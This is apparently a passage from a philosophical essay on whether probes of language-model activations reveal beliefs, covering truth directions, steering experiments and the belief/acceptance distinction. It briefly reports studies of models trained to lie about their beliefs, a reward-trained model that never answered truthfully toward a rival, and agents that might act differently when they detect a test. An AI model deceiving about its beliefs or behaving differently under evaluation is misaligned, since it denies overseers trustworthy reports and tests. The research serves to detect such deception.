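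For some purposes, all that matters about a feature is what it tracks. Peng and colleagues describe researchers who want to know what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers can compute a language model's features for thousands of headlines and see which features go with more clicks. A feature might turn out to track surprise, which nobody had thought of measuring. It doesn't matter whether the model uses this feature, because the researchers are explaining the behaviour of readers.

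Features have done less well when researchers already know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues report a study with 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another study, asking a model to mention a topic worked better than amplifying a feature for it. Peng and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers hadn't specified in advance.

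A label can predict a feature's activity well without naming what the feature refers to. A feature that is active in passages about lakes, rain and thirst would be active in the same passages in the models on both planets. The label "water" would predict its activity on either planet, even if the feature refers to H₂O on one and to XYZ on the other. This is an objection to an argument an externalist might make, that the success of tracking labels supports the reference claim because the labels name things in the world.

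## Belief as a test case: tracking truth and being used as true

Labels such as "cat" and "water" name things that a state might be about. Researchers also look for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, because they want to know what a model believes, especially when its output differs from that belief. But believing something involves more than tracking whether it is true. Someone who believes it is raining also relies on that belief, for instance by taking an umbrella.

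### Four sentences and three labels

Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates a model's activations for true and false sentences. The direction might track whether a sentence is true, whether the model takes it to be true, or whether people commonly say it. These differ only where the model or the public is wrong. For example, a model might know that the Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon, share the popular mistake that red enrages bulls, and place a Norfolk village in the wrong county.

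| Sentence | True | The model takes it to be true | People commonly say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | no | yes |
| The colour red makes bulls angry. | no | yes | yes |
| Little Snoring is in Suffolk. | no | yes | no |

Each column gives the probe's readings if the direction tracks that property. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, with ten like each of the last three rows and 970 on which all three columns agree. A direction that tracks what the model takes to be true will match the truth on 980 of them, and so will a direction that tracks what people say. An accuracy of 98 per cent therefore doesn't show which of the two a direction tracks.

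If someone asks the model whether each sentence is true and it answers honestly, it will answer no only for the one about the Great Wall. Suppose the direction tracks what the model takes to be true, and the model uses it to answer. Then pushing the activations for the Little Snoring sentence towards "false" should change that answer to no and stop the model from sending a traveller to Suffolk. If the direction tracks what people say, the push should instead change the model's answer when it is asked whether people often say the sentence. If the direction tracks truth even where the model is wrong, it already marks the Little Snoring sentence as false, although the model answers yes. The direction therefore can't explain the wrong answer, and pushing the activations along it might change nothing.

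### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree. Accuracy concerns the model's relation to the world, and requires its supposed beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where we would expect it to know the facts. Coherence concerns how the model's internal states fit together. For example, a sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its verdict.

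Use is internal too, and is the condition closest to causal role. It requires the model to use the state as one would use a belief when producing its output. Uniformity requires that one way of decoding the state work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Whether a model marks truth the same way for every subject is a fact about its internals, but Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition for a practical reason. Researchers can't make much use of a marker if they have to search for it again for every sentence.

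A state can be coherent without having anything to do with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried out a probe that Collin Burns and colleagues had designed to learn without labels. It gives a sentence the probability p⁺ and its negation the probability p⁻, and training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The probe does well if the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. In the last layer of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. These add up to almost exactly 1, but the probe had mostly learned to detect negation and was right about truth only 55 per cent of the time.

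Accuracy isn't enough to make an internal state a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. This person can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate verdicts from a model's activations even if the model never uses those verdicts.

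### Whether accuracy makes a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein want the states we count as a model's beliefs to be accurate, because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs well. They also connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity, according to which we can't make sense of a speaker unless we assume most of her beliefs are true. If Davidson is right, accuracy may be part of what makes a state a belief, not just a sign that it is one.

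Suppose engineers train a model on an encyclopedia that gives every country the wrong capital. The model would answer questions with the wrong capitals and plan journeys to them. Its states would be coherent and in use, but almost all of them would be false. It would be strange to deny that these states are beliefs, since they explain the model's mistakes just as true beliefs explain another model's successes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that whoever controls the training data could give a model terrible beliefs. They also say that requiring reasonable beliefs might be more appealing philosophically than requiring true ones. They require accuracy instead because researchers can test it more easily and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success.

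These are good reasons to treat accuracy as evidence of belief, but they don't show that accuracy is what makes a state a belief. The copies on the two servers both take their database for a test database, and although only one is right, it would be odd to say that only one believes it.

Accuracy also helps researchers decide which end of a direction means "true", since reading it backwards gives wrong verdicts on sentences about Paris, for example. Researchers can sometimes decide this without using facts about the world. Negation doesn't reveal whether the ends have been swapped, because a sentence and its negation still get opposite verdicts. But after a swap, "A and B" counts as true whenever A or B does, which is how "or" should behave. A researcher who knows which word means "and" could therefore notice the mistake.

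### Probes that failed on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the kind of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled sentences. The training sentences covered topics such as animals, cities and companies, and almost none contained a negation. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently found something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

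Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found that a model's activations for a sentence are roughly

μ + τg + τsh,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The directions g and h are the same for every topic. True and false affirmative sentences then differ by 2(g + h), so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences will look along g + h. True and false negated sentences differ by 2(g − h), and how far apart they lie along the probe's direction depends on

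(g − h) · (g + h) = ‖g‖² − ‖h‖².

If h is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe ranks negated sentences backwards. That could be why the earlier probes did worse than guessing.

A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can find g by itself. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, g ranked a random true sentence above a random false one 98 per cent of the time. A classifier based on g correctly labelled about 94 per cent of sentences on topics left out of its training. It did equally well on 104 replies from role-plays, including one where an estate agent has a reason to hide termites from a buyer. But Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on either direction.

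### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did intervene. They subtracted a model's average activations for false sentences from its average for true ones, and used the difference as a truth direction. They then gave the model statements about what Spanish words mean, which it had to label TRUE or FALSE. Let d be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. When they added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements, they measured its effect as

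(d after the push − d before it) ÷ (d for true statements − d before the push).

For example, if d averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the push raises the average for false statements to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones.

In a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, adding a direction taken from sentences about cities and their negations to false statements had an effect of 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, reports 0.88 and 0.98 for the same test. Marks and Tegmark also tried a direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train probes. It classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. Two directions can therefore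 track truth almost equally well but have very different effects on the output. Based on experiments with a toy process and people's birth years, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes the related claim that probes trained without regularisation favour directions the model doesn't use.

Marks and Tegmark's comparison with another direction complicates the result. Using text that stated no facts, they found a direction that separates passages with a likely last word from passages with an unlikely one. This direction classified truth worse than chance on some sets of sentences, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text (the correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.95). The negated statements would have made a sharper test, since their correlation is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge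 that their simple, uncontroversial sentences can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

The experiment is good evidence that the model used the direction to label statements. A belief should also affect answers to questions that don't mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the state as a belief.

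### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments give less support to the idea that a general truth direction drives what models say. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But when they steered a model along a direction common to all the kinds of truth they studied, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly, while steering along directions specific to one kind strengthened it. They suggest that models may encode a general truth direction without using it to produce truthful answers.

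In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced no orderly change in the answers. One model, trained with rewards, never answered truthfully in contexts that involved a rival, and it still never did so in 1,000 trials at each strength of push. Since its rate of truthful answers was already zero, the test could have detected only an increase. The result also doesn't show that the model made no use of the truth. Without information about the truth, the model would sometimes have answered truthfully by accident, so it probably used such information somewhere, though not in a way that this push could change.

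An attempt to make a model more truthful can also fail for the simpler reason that no push along a single direction can supply the particular fact a correct answer requires. A refusal requires no such fact, so a model can always begin one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for refusing to answer with a direction for answering correctly. Pushing along the refusal direction changed how the models opened their replies. Pushing along the correctness direction changed only a few answers, mostly to the same borderline questions, and pushes in opposite directions had similar effects. Marks and Tegmark's test avoids the need to produce a fact because the model only has to label a statement it is given.

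Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions track plain truth or honesty towards the user. They placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted the true statements as lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a probe that tracked plain truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they did not clearly track either.

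Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer network in which a truth direction arose because true statements tended to appear near other true statements. Recognising a false statement therefore helped the network predict what came next. The network memorised facts first and learned to separate true from false later. A direction learned this way would depend on the facts as the model had memorised them, so it would probably read "true" for Little Snoring. The label "what the model takes to be true" therefore fits it better than "true".

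None of this yet gives researchers a dependable way to read a model's beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the reasoning they wrote before answering to check what they believed. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to establish the models' beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

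### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that better probes would still leave a problem. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she plans his defence, but not when she decides whether to leave her children with him.

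1. Beliefs and acceptances can both guide outputs, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent.
2. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances change with what is at stake.
3. A probe shows only that some activations correlate with a label in a dataset.
4. So a probe can't show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it.
5. To find out, researchers have to observe the model's behaviour while they vary the evidence and the stakes.

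The argument is right about a single probe on a single dataset, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify beliefs by what they track. Believing that the client is innocent and accepting that he is have the same content, and both might correlate with his innocence. But premise 2 distinguishes them by what causes them to begin and end, which is part of their causal role, so someone who holds the causal-role claim can accept the distinction.

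Step 5 is less secure, because researchers can also observe internal states while they vary the context. Ying and colleagues did something similar when they asked a model science and maths questions, then asked them again after adding a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The model sometimes switched to the user's answer, though its only new evidence was the user's word. A probe trained on such cases distinguished them almost perfectly from cases in which the model kept its original answer. This doesn't establish that the model accepted the new answer without believing it, because the probe might only have detected that the user disagreed with the model. But it shows that probes can help investigate the question.

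Friedman and Duede think work on internal states should follow the study of behaviour. They use an example from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. To study a language model, they would vary the prompts, the tools, the earlier conversation and even the training. They describe a study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on matters such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also hold that internal representations aren't enough for belief without stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

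### Two agents that pass the same tests

Behaviour has its own limits, because different mechanisms can agree in every context that anyone has tested. Suppose two agents pay a company's invoices. Let e be 1 if the evidence suggests that an invoice is genuine and 0 if it doesn't, and let k be 1 if the invoice is for more than a million euros and 0 if it isn't. The agents pay when these products equal 1:

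first agent: e

second agent: e × (1 − k).

The first agent treats the invoice as genuine whenever the evidence supports it, as a believer would. The second does so only while the stakes are low, which looks more like acceptance by Friedman and Duede's standard. The two agents behave identically if the company tests them only on invoices below a million euros.

Friedman and Duede could reply that the company should have run a more severe test, one that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A test with a very large invoice would separate the agents, but the testers would have to guess that the amount matters, rather than the time of year or whether a supervisor is copied in. Some conditions are also hard to vary from outside. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, an ordinary invoice in an obvious test won't reveal this.

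A researcher who can find k among the second agent's activations can set it to 1 while the agent handles an invoice for 50 euros. If the agent then refuses to pay, she has good evidence of how it would treat a large invoice, without testing it on one. She may have looked for k only because people become more careful when more money is at stake, so Friedman and Duede are right that observing behaviour is often the best way to begin. They also concede that behaviour in one context needn't carry over to another, and regard the resulting caution as a virtue. But the company still has to decide whether to let the agent handle invoices unlike any in the tests, and knowing what makes the agent pay helps with that decision.
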